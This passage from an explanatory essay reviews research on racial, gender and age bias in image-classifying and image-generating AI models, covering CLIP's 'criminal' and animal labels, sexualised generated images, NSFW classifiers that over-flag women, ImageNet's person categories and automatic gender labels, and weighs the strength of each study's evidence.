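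One possible reason, which OpenAI did not test, is that the racial labels did not match faces equally well. In a separate test, CLIP correctly classified the race of only 58.3% of white faces, against 91.3% of all other faces combined. People seldom write "white man" in photo captions, so that label may be a weak match even for a photo of a white man, making "criminal" more likely to rank first.

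Another weakness of the label set was that all fourteen ordinary labels described men or women, with none for children. People under 20 fared worst, with about 14% receiving an animal label and about 18% a crime label. When the researchers added the label "child" and ran the test again, the share given an animal or crime label fell from 35.0% to 4.3% among three-to-nine-year-olds and from 29.5% to 14.7% among ten-to-nineteen-year-olds. Adults' results hardly changed, going from 18.5% to 18.2% for people in their forties.

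Both runs used the same model, but only one included the label "child". As with the grey T-shirt, the model used the added label for pictures it had given insulting labels when no other option fit better. OpenAI published the racial breakdown only for the run without "child", so we can't tell how much of the 14.4% for Black faces came from pictures of children.

CLIP gave a crime or animal label to 10.4% of people over 70. Nearly all of these must have been animal labels, because about 0% of that age group received crime labels.

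### More training data and the word "criminal"

In *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) adapted OpenAI's test to measure the effect of training the same network on more data. They used the 597 Chicago Face Database portraits that Barlas and colleagues had sent to commercial taggers. The sitters had chosen their own race and gender labels. Birhane and colleagues kept OpenAI's seven insulting labels, dropped the fourteen that combined race and gender, and added "human being", the only one of the eight options that was not insulting.

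The researchers compared three versions of a network design called ViT-L-14: OpenAI's original and two open models, one trained on 400 million image-text pairs (LAION-400M) and the other on 2.32 billion (LAION-2B-en).

| Training data | "Human being", all portraits | "Criminal", Black men | "Criminal", Black women | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own | 13.4% | 20.4% | 22.1% | 75.3% |
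| LAION-400M | 18.6% | 14.0% | 21.2% | 73.9% |
| LAION-2B-en | 9.4% | 77.4% | 41.3% | 75.4% |

The model trained on the smaller LAION dataset labelled 13 of the 93 Black men "criminal", and the one trained on the larger dataset labelled 72. The second model was also 1.5 points more accurate on ImageNet, the score that developers usually quote, so anyone choosing between the two by that score would have picked it.

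A year later, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues extended the test to 14 models in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (2024). Only three network designs had both a LAION-400M and a LAION-2B version, so the comparison of dataset sizes covers only those three. The table gives the share of men labelled "criminal" for the smaller dataset, then the larger. The first two designs have about 150 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the third, ViT-L-14, has 428 million.

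| Men | ViT-B-32 | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 99% → 80% | 89% → 49% | 12% → 77% |
| Latino | 98% → 51% | 84% → 38% | 2% → 71% |
| White | 89% → 33% | 63% → 27% | 8% → 61% |
| Asian | 89% → 10% | 42% → 10% | 0% → 29% |

(The starting figure for Black men in ViT-L-14 is 12% here and 14% in the earlier paper, apparently because the later one averages two saved versions of the model.)

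In the two smaller designs, more data made "criminal" less common for men of every group. Only the largest design supports the claim in a press release from the Mozilla Foundation (2024), where Birhane was an adviser, that models become more likely to classify people of colour as criminals as their datasets grow. In all six comparisons, Black men received the label more often than white men.

The 77.4% should be read alongside the 2024 paper's results for the other labels. With the larger dataset, the share of Black men whom ViT-L-14 labelled "criminal" rose by 63 percentage points, while "suspicious person" fell by 65 and "human being" rose by about one. One insult had mostly replaced another, so the share of Black men who received some insult barely changed. "Criminal" is arguably the worse of the two, since it asserts guilt and "suspicious person" only hints at it.

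Use of the label "human being" fell from 18.6% to 9.4% overall, mostly because it was applied less often to women. It fell by 56 percentage points for white women, 41 for Latina women and 15 for Black women, but rose by 50 points for Asian men.

Nobody has fully explained these shifts. Birhane and colleagues suspect that the quality of the added data is responsible, because a hate-speech detector flagged slightly more of the larger dataset's captions. But the smaller models learned from the same captions and shifted in the opposite direction, so caption quality can't be the only cause. Perhaps only a larger network learns the subtler associations in a larger dataset. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, found that CLIP models trained on more data had biased impressions of faces that more closely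 resembled people's own. That is consistent with the result for ViT-L-14 but doesn't explain the results for the two smaller models.

### Animal labels in later models

Animal labels almost disappeared from the Chicago tests. The 2024 paper's figures show scores close to zero for all four animal labels, whatever the design or dataset, although one sentence in the paper reads as though the models had classed everybody as animals. The pictures may partly explain the low scores, since the Chicago portraits are sharp studio photographs of adults, while many FairFace pictures are less clear.

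*DataComp* (2023), a project that built and compared training datasets for models like CLIP, provides a closer comparison because it also used FairFace. The project trained models on CommonPool, the collection that Hong and colleagues later examined, and repeated OpenAI's test on the two best. The paper gives the highest rate of non-human labels for any group as 0.1%, although its table shows 0.2% for white faces in a second set of photographs, UTKFace. Both figures are far below CLIP's 14.4%.

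OpenAI had offered the crime and animal labels together, while *DataComp* tested them separately, each time alongside the labels for race and gender. This difference can't have made the test easier, because removing the crime labels could only have raised the animal rate or left it unchanged. If "gorilla" scores higher than twenty other labels for a face, it still scores highest when three of them are removed.

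Something else must have changed, either in the models or in details such as the sentence in which each label was placed. The researchers had blurred the faces in CommonPool before training, but this does not seem to explain the low animal rates on FairFace, because one of the two models had also learned from outside datasets with unblurred faces and its rates were just as low.

Crime labels remained common, but the two models distributed them differently across groups, even though the faces and labels were the same in both runs. The model trained only on CommonPool gave them to 24.3% of white faces in FairFace, its highest rate, and to 4.4% of Black faces, its lowest. The model with the extra data gave them to 35.3% of Southeast Asian faces and 16.8% of white faces, its lowest rate.

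The FairFace tests, which included racial labels among the options, therefore show no stable racial order for crime labels. In the Chicago tests, which had no racial labels, Black men always ranked above white men. This difference would be expected if the racial labels drew some faces away from the crime labels more than others, as may have happened in OpenAI's test. But the two sets of tests also used different pictures and models, so comparing them can't settle whether the racial labels were the cause.

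### The forced-choice objection

Critics of these tests can argue that the researchers' choice of labels produced the insults. The classifier has to choose from the list it is given. When seven of the eight options are insulting, and the eighth is a phrase that hardly anyone would use to caption a portrait, a high rate of insults reflects the list more than the model.

Good evidence supports this objection. A program that picked one of Birhane's eight labels at random would choose "human being" 12.5% of the time, and the three ViT-L-14 models chose it 9.4%, 13.4% and 18.6% of the time. Adding "child" removed most of the insults from young children's pictures in OpenAI's test. The same effect occurs with harmless labels. Radford and colleagues had CLIP choose between descriptions of 515 surveillance-camera pictures, and it was right 91.8% of the time. When they added a wrong description close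 to the right one, such as a car park with a red car instead of a white one, accuracy fell to 51.1%.

Birhane and colleagues concede much of this, writing that other researchers could reverse their results by changing the labels, replacing "human being" with a synonym or choosing a different network. They respond that they made the most ordinary choice at every step, even copying the example code, and still found large disparities.

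People who use these models choose label sets, just as researchers do. Radford and colleagues give the example of a department store that uses CLIP to pick out shoplifters. A shop that typed in "customer" and "shoplifter" would force the model to label real people as one or the other, with no researcher there to point out that both labels might fit badly. OpenAI's researchers similarly concluded that "class design", the choice of labels, can increase or reduce the harm a model does.

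This reply justifies running the tests, but it doesn't justify every number they produce. The 77.4% shows that, for 72 Black men, "criminal" was a closer match than seven other phrases, most of them absurd. It doesn't estimate how often the model would give Black men insulting labels in some other use.

Everyone in the Chicago portraits wears the same grey T-shirt and was classified using the same eight labels, yet ViT-L-14 trained on the larger dataset labelled 77% of Black men and 7% of Asian women "criminal". A bad list of labels can explain why the rates are high, but on its own it can't explain why they differ so much between groups, unless it suits some groups worse than others. This happened with children in FairFace, so a disparity found with one list needs checking with another. So far, Black men have been labelled "criminal" more often than white men only in tests without racial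 labels.

### A label set that nobody built to insult

Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models*, used ImageNet's standard 1,000 categories instead of a list with many insults, and added "people" and "face". The list has no crime labels, but 20 of its categories count as harmful when applied to a person: 18 apes and monkeys, "pig" and "cockroach".

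The Meta researchers took the faces from Casual Conversations, a collection of videos of people who agreed to take part and reported their own age and gender. The second edition covers 5,567 people in seven countries. The videos come with ratings of apparent skin tone on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale from dermatology.

On average, the models gave harmful results for 72.9% of the darkest-skinned group and 21.6% of people with lighter skin. BLIP-2, a newer vision-language model that outperforms CLIP on standard tests, had lower rates but a wider relative gap, 44.5% against 6.7%. For 245 people, about 4.4% of the participants, every video produced a harmful result.

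These rates are much higher than any others reported, partly because of how they were counted. Hazirbas and colleagues looked at each model's top five labels and called the result harmful if at least three were on the harmful list. Only two of the 1,002 labels plainly describe a human being, so a model could rank "people" first and "face" second, and the result would still count as harmful if the other three labels were kinds of monkey. ImageNet has so many monkey labels that several tend to appear in the top five together.

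The same count was used for everyone, though, and gave very different results for dark and light skin. Nobody had picked ImageNet's categories to provoke an insult, so the critics' main complaint about the earlier tests has less force here. The study still does not separate skin tone from differences in lighting, cameras or country that may go along with it.

Results by gender were less consistent. One CLIP model produced harmful labels for 57.5% of women and 27.5% of men, while BLIP-2 produced them for 33.6% of women and 45.7% of men. Face masks sharply reduced harmful labels in every model. The researchers infer that the models may have relied on the nose and mouth, which would be consistent with confusing human and ape faces.

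### Models that answer in sentences

A chat model that accepts pictures can respond with any text, including that it can't tell. Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024), in *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested four such models from 2023: LLaVA, mPLUG-Owl, InstructBLIP and miniGPT-4. They used an image generator to make four versions of each of 50 scenes, showing a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman in nearly identical surroundings. The resulting 200 pictures gave them much better control over the background than photographs allow.

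Ten of the scenes could suggest a crime. Someone opening a window might be a burglar or the owner of the house, and someone in a ski mask might be a robber or a skier. The researchers asked each model three times per picture which it was. They scored innocent answers as 1, criminal answers as −1 and everything else as 0. None of the four models showed a statistically significant difference between Black and white people. With only 60 answers per race from each model, the test could have missed a modest bias, but it found no gap close to the size of those in the Chicago portraits.

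The same pictures gave a different result when the researchers asked for descriptions, stories and first-person accounts, then looked for words that appeared much more often for one group than for the others. Three of the ten scenes showed clear bias against Black men or Black women. In one, each person wears an orange prison jumpsuit. All four models used words such as "prisoner" or "criminal" for the Black man, three did for the white man, and none did for the white woman. One model had her say that the suit made her feel like "a hard worker and professional".

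A jumpsuit can reasonably suggest prison, but the models showed bias in whose jumpsuit they explained innocently. In a courtroom scene, some models linked the Black man or the Black woman with crime, and none did so for either white person. One model mentioned a gun that wasn't in the picture when a Black person wore a ski mask or held a baseball bat. But of the people in ski masks, miniGPT-4 described only the white man as a criminal. Fraser and Kiritchenko present this part of the study as illustrative, and its ten scenes are too few to estimate rates.

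Even so, the study is a warning about forced choices, because a choice between two answers hid associations that appeared once the models could write freely. OpenAI's label set had the opposite effect, making CLIP look worse than it would have with "child" on the list.

No published study appears to have repeated OpenAI's animal-label test on the chat models that people use in 2026, but recent work has examined related stereotypes. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) put five versions of the question "Is the person in the image polite?" to five open vision-language models, and all five models' answers differed significantly between groups. Politeness doesn't show in a face, so any such difference is a stereotype, though statistical significance doesn't show how large the differences were. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) asked two models to alter photographs of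 faces to look, for example, Black, Asian or gay. The models often complied, sometimes refused the same kind of request, and frequently exaggerated stereotypes in the resulting pictures.

At least one newer model has labelled a person as an animal. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) reports that Google's open model Gemma-3 correctly described an upright portrait of an elderly man, but called him "a very old proboscis monkey" when the image was turned on its side and a gorilla when it was upside down. The paper attributes the errors to the man's wrinkles; CLIP also gave animal labels to some people over 70. This example involves only one man's portrait and doesn't compare racial groups, but it shows that a recent chat-style model can still mistake a person for an ape, even without a list of offensive labels to choose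 from.

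## Sexualised images of women and girls

Objectification means treating a person as a body, a collection of body parts or an instrument for other people's use. It fits Haslam's mechanistic form of dehumanisation because people who look at sexualised photographs of women tend to attribute fewer thoughts, emotions and intentions to those women. Unlike the gorilla label, which classed Alciné's friend as an animal, an objectifying picture shows a human being but presents her as something to look at or use.

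Sexual content differs from objectification. A nude portrait can convey its subject's character, and a program that associates a fully dressed surgeon with sex objectifies her although nothing in her photograph is sexual. Automated detectors detect nudity and suggestive poses, so they can count sexualised pictures but can't measure whether a picture presents anyone as a person.

### Objectification in CLIP models

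*Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification* (Wolfe, Yang and colleagues, 2022) tested eight CLIP-type models from OpenAI and one trained on LAION-400M, all of which are now old.

The researchers used photographs that psychologists had made to study objectification. Ten white women posed from the waist up with angry, sad and happy expressions, sometimes in a black shirt and sometimes in a black bra. If the models shared the human bias, they would connect the women in shirts more strongly with words for emotions. For anger, the test works like this:

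1. Take one photograph and average its cosine similarity to 30 phrases that name the emotion, such as "angry woman".
2. Subtract its average similarity to the same phrases without the emotion, such as "woman". Call the result *s*.
3. Average *s* over the 20 photographs with shirts and over the 20 with bras, and subtract the bra average from the shirt average.
4. Divide by the standard deviation of *s* across all 40 photographs, a measure of how much they vary.

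In symbols, *d* = (mean *s*, shirts − mean *s*, bras) / SD(*s*). By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

When the anger was easy to see, seven of the nine models had statistically significant effects, ranging from 0.70 to 1.37. Five had significant effects for sadness, ranging from 0.51 to 1.61. The results for happiness were inconsistent, with two models showing the expected effect and one showing the reverse, at −1.08. That model, OpenAI's ViT-L-14, also had no significant effect for anger or sadness, so the bias doesn't follow from CLIP's design alone. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that happy faces are so common online that "happy" adds little to a description, but they didn't test this.

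These effect sizes are easy to overinterpret. Forty carefully matched photographs may vary so little that a tiny difference in similarity produces a large *d*. The number also doesn't show which photographs and phrases caused the difference. Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024), in *ML-EAT*, later described the measure as ambiguous and hard to interpret, and proposed reporting the separate associations as well.

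The 2022 study also mapped which parts of a photograph most affected its match with a phrase like "a photo of a happy person". On average, the maps highlighted only the face when the women wore shirts, but the face and chest when they wore bras. A captioning program built on CLIP wrote 1,000 captions for each photograph. It used words for the woman's emotion at most about half as often when she wore a bra as when she wore a shirt, and it hardly ever described an angry woman in a bra as angry.

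The bra may distract CLIP only because it is the oddest thing in the picture, in which case another conspicuous item might distract it just as much. The study can't rule this out, because it had no photographs of men and no other conspicuous item for comparison. But psychologists think that objectification works partly by drawing attention from the face to the body, so the distraction may itself be the bias.

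Wolfe and colleagues also compared ordinary photographs of women and men at work, using 20 of each sex for scientists, doctors and chief executives. They measured whether models associated the women's pictures more with phrases such as "person to kiss" and less with job titles than the men's. The effect was significant in eight models for executives, seven for doctors and three for scientists, with *d* reaching 1.20. The ambiguity of *d* is a serious problem here because a model that associated men strongly with "CEO" could get the same score as one that associated women with sex, and only the second association would be objectifying.

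The last experiment used two image generators, VQGAN-CLIP and an early Stable Diffusion. The prompts gave only an age from 12 to 18 and the word "girl" or "boy". For girls of a given age, an automatic detector classed up to 73% of VQGAN-CLIP's images and up to 42% of Stable Diffusion's as sexualised. For boys, the figure never exceeded 9%.

For ethical reasons, the researchers did not look at the pictures of under-18s, so they checked the detector on VQGAN-CLIP's pictures for age 18. Two people judged 75% and 88% of the female pictures to be sexualised, and 9% and 12% of the male ones. The detector had flagged 47% of the female pictures and 3% of the male ones, so it undercounted both. Many of the female pictures objectified women by leaving out the head and showing only parts of a body.

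### What Stable Diffusion drew for "a person"

Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, studied Stable Diffusion 2.1, now an older system. Their basic prompt was "a front-facing photo of a person", which they varied by gender (man, woman or person of nonbinary gender), six continents and 27 countries to make 136 prompts. They generated 50 pictures for each prompt, let the random starting noise vary as it would for an ordinary user, and reran nothing.

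To compare two prompts, the researchers used CLIP to convert each picture into a list of numbers. They calculated the cosine similarity between each of the 50 pictures from one prompt and each of the 50 from the other, then averaged the 2,500 results. They also compared the pictures by eye. Averages above 0.63 mostly corresponded to pictures they judged "very similar", and averages between 0.28 and 0.41 to pictures they judged "somewhat dissimilar".

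The pictures of "a person" were most similar to those of people from the United States (0.77) and Australia (0.74), and least similar to those of people from Ethiopia (0.34) and Papua New Guinea (0.31). Europe scored 0.71 and North America 0.68, while Africa and Asia scored just over 0.4. "Man" scored 0.64, "woman" 0.59 and "person of nonbinary gender" 0.41.

Ghosh and Caliskan conclude that this model depicts a "person" as a light-skinned Western man. The evidence is stronger for "light-skinned" and "Western" than for "man", because the gap between men and women is small, and for Bangladesh, Mexico and Egypt the pictures of a "person" were closer to those of a woman than a man.

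CLIP has biases of its own, which makes it an awkward tool for measuring this. Ghosh and Caliskan respond that Stable Diffusion relies on CLIP anyway, but a shared bias would still distort the measurement. Their visual inspection of the images is better evidence. The default faces were light-skinned, and they saw no Indigenous people among the pictures of Americans. Pictures of "a person from Oceania" looked like Australians and New Zealanders, and very little like Papua New Guineans.

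The pictures of people from Papua New Guinea, Egypt, Bangladesh and Ethiopia also varied much less than those of Americans or Britons. Haslam's mechanistic form of dehumanisation includes treating people as interchangeable, and showing 50 nearly identical faces comes close to that even without sexual content.

The researchers found the sexualised pictures by accident. Stable Diffusion's safety filter replaced suspect pictures with black squares, and the squares became frequent when the researchers requested pictures of women from Latin America and some other regions. They then ran the pictures through the detector that Wolfe and colleagues had used, which scores how "sexy" and how "neutral" a picture is.

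| Woman from | "Sexy" | "Neutral" |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Colombia | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Peru | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Mexico | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| India | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| USA | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Egypt | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Australia | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| UK | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| Ethiopia | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| Japan | 0.13 | 0.90 |

Pictures of men averaged 0.04 for "sexy". The four Latin American countries scored clearly higher than the others, and the scores for Venezuela, Colombia and Peru would have been higher still if the filter hadn't removed 17 of their 150 pictures.

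The paper's title refers to women of colour in general, but the table doesn't support that. Egyptian women scored below American women, and Ethiopian and Japanese women scored below British women. Indian women scored slightly above American women for "sexy", but also for "neutral". Ghosh and Caliskan do say, without giving a count, that the pictures of Indian and Egyptian women emphasised breasts and hips, while those of American and European women were mostly headshots.

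The exact values are also suspect. The detector is meant to give the probability of each of five alternative categories, yet for most of these countries the two averages add up to more than 1, and the paper doesn't explain why. The ranking is probably more reliable than the values, since the black squares came from a separate filter and also pointed to Latin America.

Web search showed a similar pattern before these generators existed. DW's *'Racy' women on Google image search* (2021) analysed more than 20,000 images and websites and found that searches for "Brazilian women", "Thai women" and "Ukrainian women" were more likely than searches for "American women" to bring up pictures that Google's own software rated "racy". Most Ukrainian women are white, so skin colour alone can't explain the pattern; people also hold sexual stereotypes about particular nationalities.

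### Black girls drawn as older

Adultification is the tendency to see Black girls as older, less innocent and more sexually experienced than white girls of the same age. Research on people links it to harsher treatment at school and by the police. In *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, Castleman and Korolova (2025) looked for this bias in four image generators: Meta's image generator, Playground v2.5, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev.

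The researchers asked each model for a Black or white girl of 10, 14 or 18 wearing a dress, and collected 360 pictures per model. Each prompt included "beautiful", "attractive" or an openly sexual adjective, so the prompts were not neutral. The researchers recruited 192 people in the United States to estimate each girl's age and rate how revealing her clothes were, from 1 to 5. Each picture got six ratings.

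The table gives the raters' average age estimate for Black girls minus their estimate for white girls, in years. An asterisk marks differences significant at the 5% level.

| Age in prompt | Meta | Playground | Stable Diffusion | FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −1.2* | −0.4 |
| 14 | 1.2* | 0.8 | −0.5 | −2.7 |
| 18 | 2.2* | 3.5* | 2.5* | −0.5 |

The Black girls in Playground's pictures also wore more revealing clothes at every age, by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Meta's gap was 0.2 to 0.3 points and was significant only at age 10. The other two models had no significant gap in clothing.

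Castleman and Korolova conclude that Meta's model and Playground adultify Black girls. However, the biggest age gaps are at 18, when the girl in the prompt is already an adult. At younger ages, the only significant gap in which Black girls were judged older than white girls is Meta's at 14, so the evidence for ten-year-olds is their clothing. Some of the effect may also come from the raters, since people often adultify Black girls, but this can't explain all of it, because the raters judged Stable Diffusion's Black ten-year-olds to be younger than its white ones.

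Stable Diffusion and FLUX showed no consistent racial gap, but for ages 14 and 18 they depicted girls of both races in more revealing clothes than the other two models did. Neither model refused any requests. An audit that measured only differences between groups would still rank them above Meta's model.

Neutral prompts can also produce sexual content. Students in Ghana, Nigeria and India who tested older generators for *Going PLACES* reported frequent over-sexualisation. One request for two people sharing an umbrella in a downpour returned pictures flagged for "sexual intimacy".

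### Photographs that software calls "racy"

Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell classifiers that platforms can use to detect and hide nude or suggestive images. For The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023), two journalists ran hundreds of photographs through the three companies' tools. One photograph, from the US National Cancer Institute, demonstrated a breast examination. Google's tool gave it the highest score for raciness, Microsoft's classified it as "explicitly sexual in nature" with 82% confidence, and Amazon's labelled it "explicit nudity". Microsoft's tool also rated a photograph of a pregnant belly as sexually suggestive with 90% confidence.

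In another comparison, Microsoft's tool gave two women in underwear a raciness score of 96% and two men in underwear 14%. One of the journalists, Gianluca Mauro, then photographed himself. His photos scored below 22% when he was bare-chested, 97% when he wore a bra and 99% when he held one beside him. The classifier had evidently learned to associate bras with raciness, regardless of whose body was near them.

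Microsoft replied that its initial results did not suggest a higher rate of false alarms for women. Amazon said that its service only returns labels and doesn't decide what is appropriate. The Guardian's examples can't show whether false alarms are more common for women, because journalists publish the most striking examples. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) provide more systematic evidence in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*. They audited three widely used classifiers and found that pictures of women doing everyday things set off false alarms more often than pictures of men.

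That finding also matters for the studies of image generators, which relied on a detector of this kind. Wolfe and colleagues' result for 18-year-olds does not depend on the detector alone, because human judges saw an even larger gap. Ghosh and Caliskan cite the same comparison with human judges to defend their work, but it covered images from a different generator and did not compare nationalities.

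A filter that over-flags women reduces the amount of sexual content on a platform, and a platform with young users might reasonably accept many false alarms, because hiding a harmless photograph usually does less damage than showing pornography to a child. This justifies a strict filter, but not one that is stricter about women than about men.

The classifier judges a woman's picture by the use others might make of her body, which is very close to the definition of objectification. A defender could reply that it only predicts how viewers will react, and that many viewers do find women in underwear more sexual than men in underwear. The prediction may be accurate, but the picture is still being judged on that basis. The defence also fails for the breast examination, because the woman there is a patient.

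Users see only the effects of the score. Bec Wood, an Australian photographer whose subjects include pregnancy and breastfeeding, finds all her clients through Instagram. She told The Guardian that the platform had removed some of her pictures and kept others out of its recommendations. She now covers nipples in her photographs, although she finds this offensive to women and started the work to oppose that kind of pressure. Instagram's owner, Meta, declined to comment, and nobody outside the company can tell which classifier was responsible. Margaret Mitchell argued that hiding such pictures makes it normal to expect women to cover up more than men.

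A filter can be too strict about women's bodies, for example by blocking a picture of a bra, and still miss images that its users consider indecent. In *Going PLACES*, Google's filter ShieldGemma 2 passed 85% of the images that participants had marked as sexually explicit, though some of these were probably disagreements about standards, as with the shared umbrella.

Filtering also leaves the generator unchanged. Stable Diffusion's filter replaced the most explicit pictures of Venezuelan women with black squares, but the pictures that got through were still the most sexualised in Ghosh and Caliskan's table. Someone who wanted an ordinary portrait of a Venezuelan woman was likely to get a sexualised one or, in some cases, a black square.

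## Labels that sort people by race, gender or character

The label "gorilla" on a woman's portrait is clearly wrong, but the label "woman" is harder to judge. Some critics think image systems shouldn't sort people by gender or race at all, even when nearly everyone would accept the answer, because a picture can't settle either one. The same objection can be made to labels like "criminal" and "failure", and it reached a wide public in 2019 through ImageNet.

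### ImageNet's person categories

The 1,000 ImageNet categories that most researchers use include only three kinds of people: scuba divers, bridegrooms and baseball players. The full collection had 2,832 person categories, which held about 8% of its pictures. Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen examined these categories in *Excavating AI*, an essay published in September 2019. They report that the label on a photograph of a woman smiling in a bikini began "slattern, slut". A child in sunglasses was labelled a "failure, loser", and a woman asleep in an aeroplane seat a "snob". Assistant professors and associate professors had separate categories, though a person's face doesn't show their academic rank.

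ImageNet took these words from WordNet, whose compilers had no reason to consider whether a noun could be photographed. A web search will return pictures even for "failure", and people tend to answer yes when asked whether a named thing is in a picture. ImageNet's builders dropped the words that WordNet's definitions marked as offensive, but they missed many other offensive words.

Crawford and Paglen also launched ImageNet Roulette, a website where visitors could upload a photograph of themselves. The program found the face, passed it to a model trained only on the person categories, and returned the picture with a label. In *ImageNet Roulette*, Paglen calls the project "a provocation". As evidence, it has the same weakness as the forced-choice tests of CLIP, because the model could only output one of the categories it was given. It showed the public which labels the dataset contained, but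 it isn't evidence that commercial products were using them.

ImageNet's own team had begun a review a year before the essay came out, and had disabled downloads of the full collection in January 2019. Yang, Qinami and colleagues describe two rounds of filtering in *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019). First, 12 graduate students flagged words that were offensive in themselves, such as slurs, and words that could offend when applied to someone, such as "orphan", "separatist" and "Zen Buddhist". They judged 1,593 of the 2,832 categories unsafe. Paid online workers then rated, from 1 to 5, how easily each of the other 1,239 categories brought an image to mind. Only 158 averaged 4 or more, the researchers' cut-off for a category that pictures can represent.

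That rating measures what people can imagine, which isn't always what a photograph can show. Yang and colleagues point out that "daughter" scored a perfect 5, although nothing visible separates daughters from other women and girls. Stereotypes also make a word easy to picture. "Bridegroom" also scored 5, and the researchers call its imagery highly culturally biased. The test removes words like "philanthropist", for which people have no shared mental picture, but it doesn't measure whether the pictures people do share are fair.

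In March 2021 the ImageNet team removed 2,702 person categories, leaving 130, according to ImageNet (2021). The standard 1,000 categories did not change. The Art Newspaper (2019) reported that Crawford and Paglen had welcomed the plan as a "first step" but doubted that such "technical de-biasing" would solve the deeper problem. In their essay, they also warn that deleting a dataset leaves downloaded copies in use and makes it harder to trace where a working system learned its labels.

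Crawford and Paglen go further and argue that labelled training sets assume every concept has an essence that shows up in pictures. This seems too strong. A program can pick out trumpeters by their trumpets without anyone assuming that trumpeters share an essence. The objection is much stronger against the label "kleptomaniac". It is harder to say how well it applies to gender and race, because people judge both by sight and are sometimes wrong.

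### The case against automatic gender labels

Critics start from the claim that appearance doesn't determine identity. Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, describes a traditional Western view that there are only two genders, that nobody can change theirs, and that the body determines it. Transgender people, whose gender differs from the sex assigned to them at birth, don't fit this view, and neither do non-binary people, who are neither men nor women. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, make a similar argument about race. Until the 1960 census, interviewers in the United States decided which race to record for each person, and afterwards people reported their own. A person's recorded race can still differ between police files in the same jurisdiction.

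Katzman and colleagues argue that a binary gender classifier relies on the beliefs that appearance reveals gender and that there are only two genders. Keyes looked for such beliefs in 58 research papers on gender recognition published between 1995 and 2017, and found that 94.8% treated gender as binary, 72.4% as unchangeable and 60.3% as a matter of physical features. These figures include assumptions that Keyes inferred from the wording, so another reader might count somewhat differently. Some of the wording leaves little doubt, though, as when the researchers behind one paper wrote that they suspected a face tagged female was "a man in a wig".

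The creators of these datasets seldom explain their categories. Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues examined the documentation of 92 face databases in *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (2020). In 33 of them every picture had a gender label, but the creators of only four explained how the labels were chosen. Fifteen also had race labels, which the creators explained in six cases. Microsoft's researchers described the people in their celebrity database, MS-Celeb-1M, as "Caucasian", "Mongoloid" and "Negroid", which they took to be all the major races in the world.

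If both claims are right, a gender classifier will misdescribe some people however well its developers train it. Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, measured how often this happened in four commercial services from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft. They collected 2,450 public Instagram portraits, 350 posted with each of seven gender hashtags, and treated the hashtag as the correct answer.

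| Hashtag | Average accuracy | Lowest service | Highest service |
|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 98.3% | 95.1% | 100% |
| #man | 97.6% | 95.4% | 99.4% |
| #transwoman | 87.3% | 77.4% | 94.3% |
| #transman | 70.5% | 61.7% | 76.0% |

The other three hashtags were #agender, #genderqueer and #nonbinary. The researchers recorded 0% accuracy for these without needing to measure it, because every service offered only two gender labels.

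In each of the four services, accuracy was at least 22 percentage points lower for #transman than for #man. The table doesn't estimate the error rate for trans men in general, because people who post under #transman aren't a random sample of trans men, and some may have been early in their transition. An average over the whole population would hardly show the gap, because few people are trans. Keyes argues that errors which fall mainly on one group are discrimination, and that trans people are already misgendered nearly everywhere else.

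Gender classifiers mislabel other people too. Keyes cites a study of Twitter profiles in which, among users who called themselves a "girl", "wife" or "mom", the Chinese service Face++ classified only 82% as female, and only 86% of those who used words like "husband" or "dad" as male. Some of the profile pictures probably showed somebody else.

A wrong label can be dangerous when someone acts on it. Researchers had proposed putting gender recognition at the doors of toilets and changing rooms, to alert an operator when someone of the "wrong" gender walked in. Keyes points out that the operator might demand identity papers or call the police, who already treat trans people badly in many places. Another proposal was a billboard that advertises cars to men and dresses to women. A trans man who sees it switch to dresses learns that the machine classified him as a woman, and so does anyone nearby.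 These were mostly proposals when Keyes wrote, so the paper describes possible harms without measuring how often they had occurred.

A gender label can be welcome. Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker describe a trans woman who posted a smiling selfie on a day when she was distressed about her gender. Computer vision services labelled the photo "lady" and "girl", which the researchers think might have pleased her.

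A developer can object that the software detects only how people look, not who they are. Clarifai, for example, called its classifier "gender appearance", and the classifier returned "masculine" or "feminine". When Yang and colleagues checked who appeared in ImageNet, they recorded perceived gender and let their workers answer "unsure". On this reading, "woman" means only that most observers would take the person for a woman, which researchers can test.

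This is a good defence of a carefully worded label, but the wording tends to get lost. For one example portrait, IBM's service returned "FEMALE" under the heading "gender", with a score above 0.999. A developer could not tell from this output that the label recorded an impression, and the near-perfect score made it look like a measurement. Renaming the label also doesn't give a non-binary person a better answer. It does make a social category look less like a natural fact, as long as the people who build on the label keep the new name.

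### When someone needs the label

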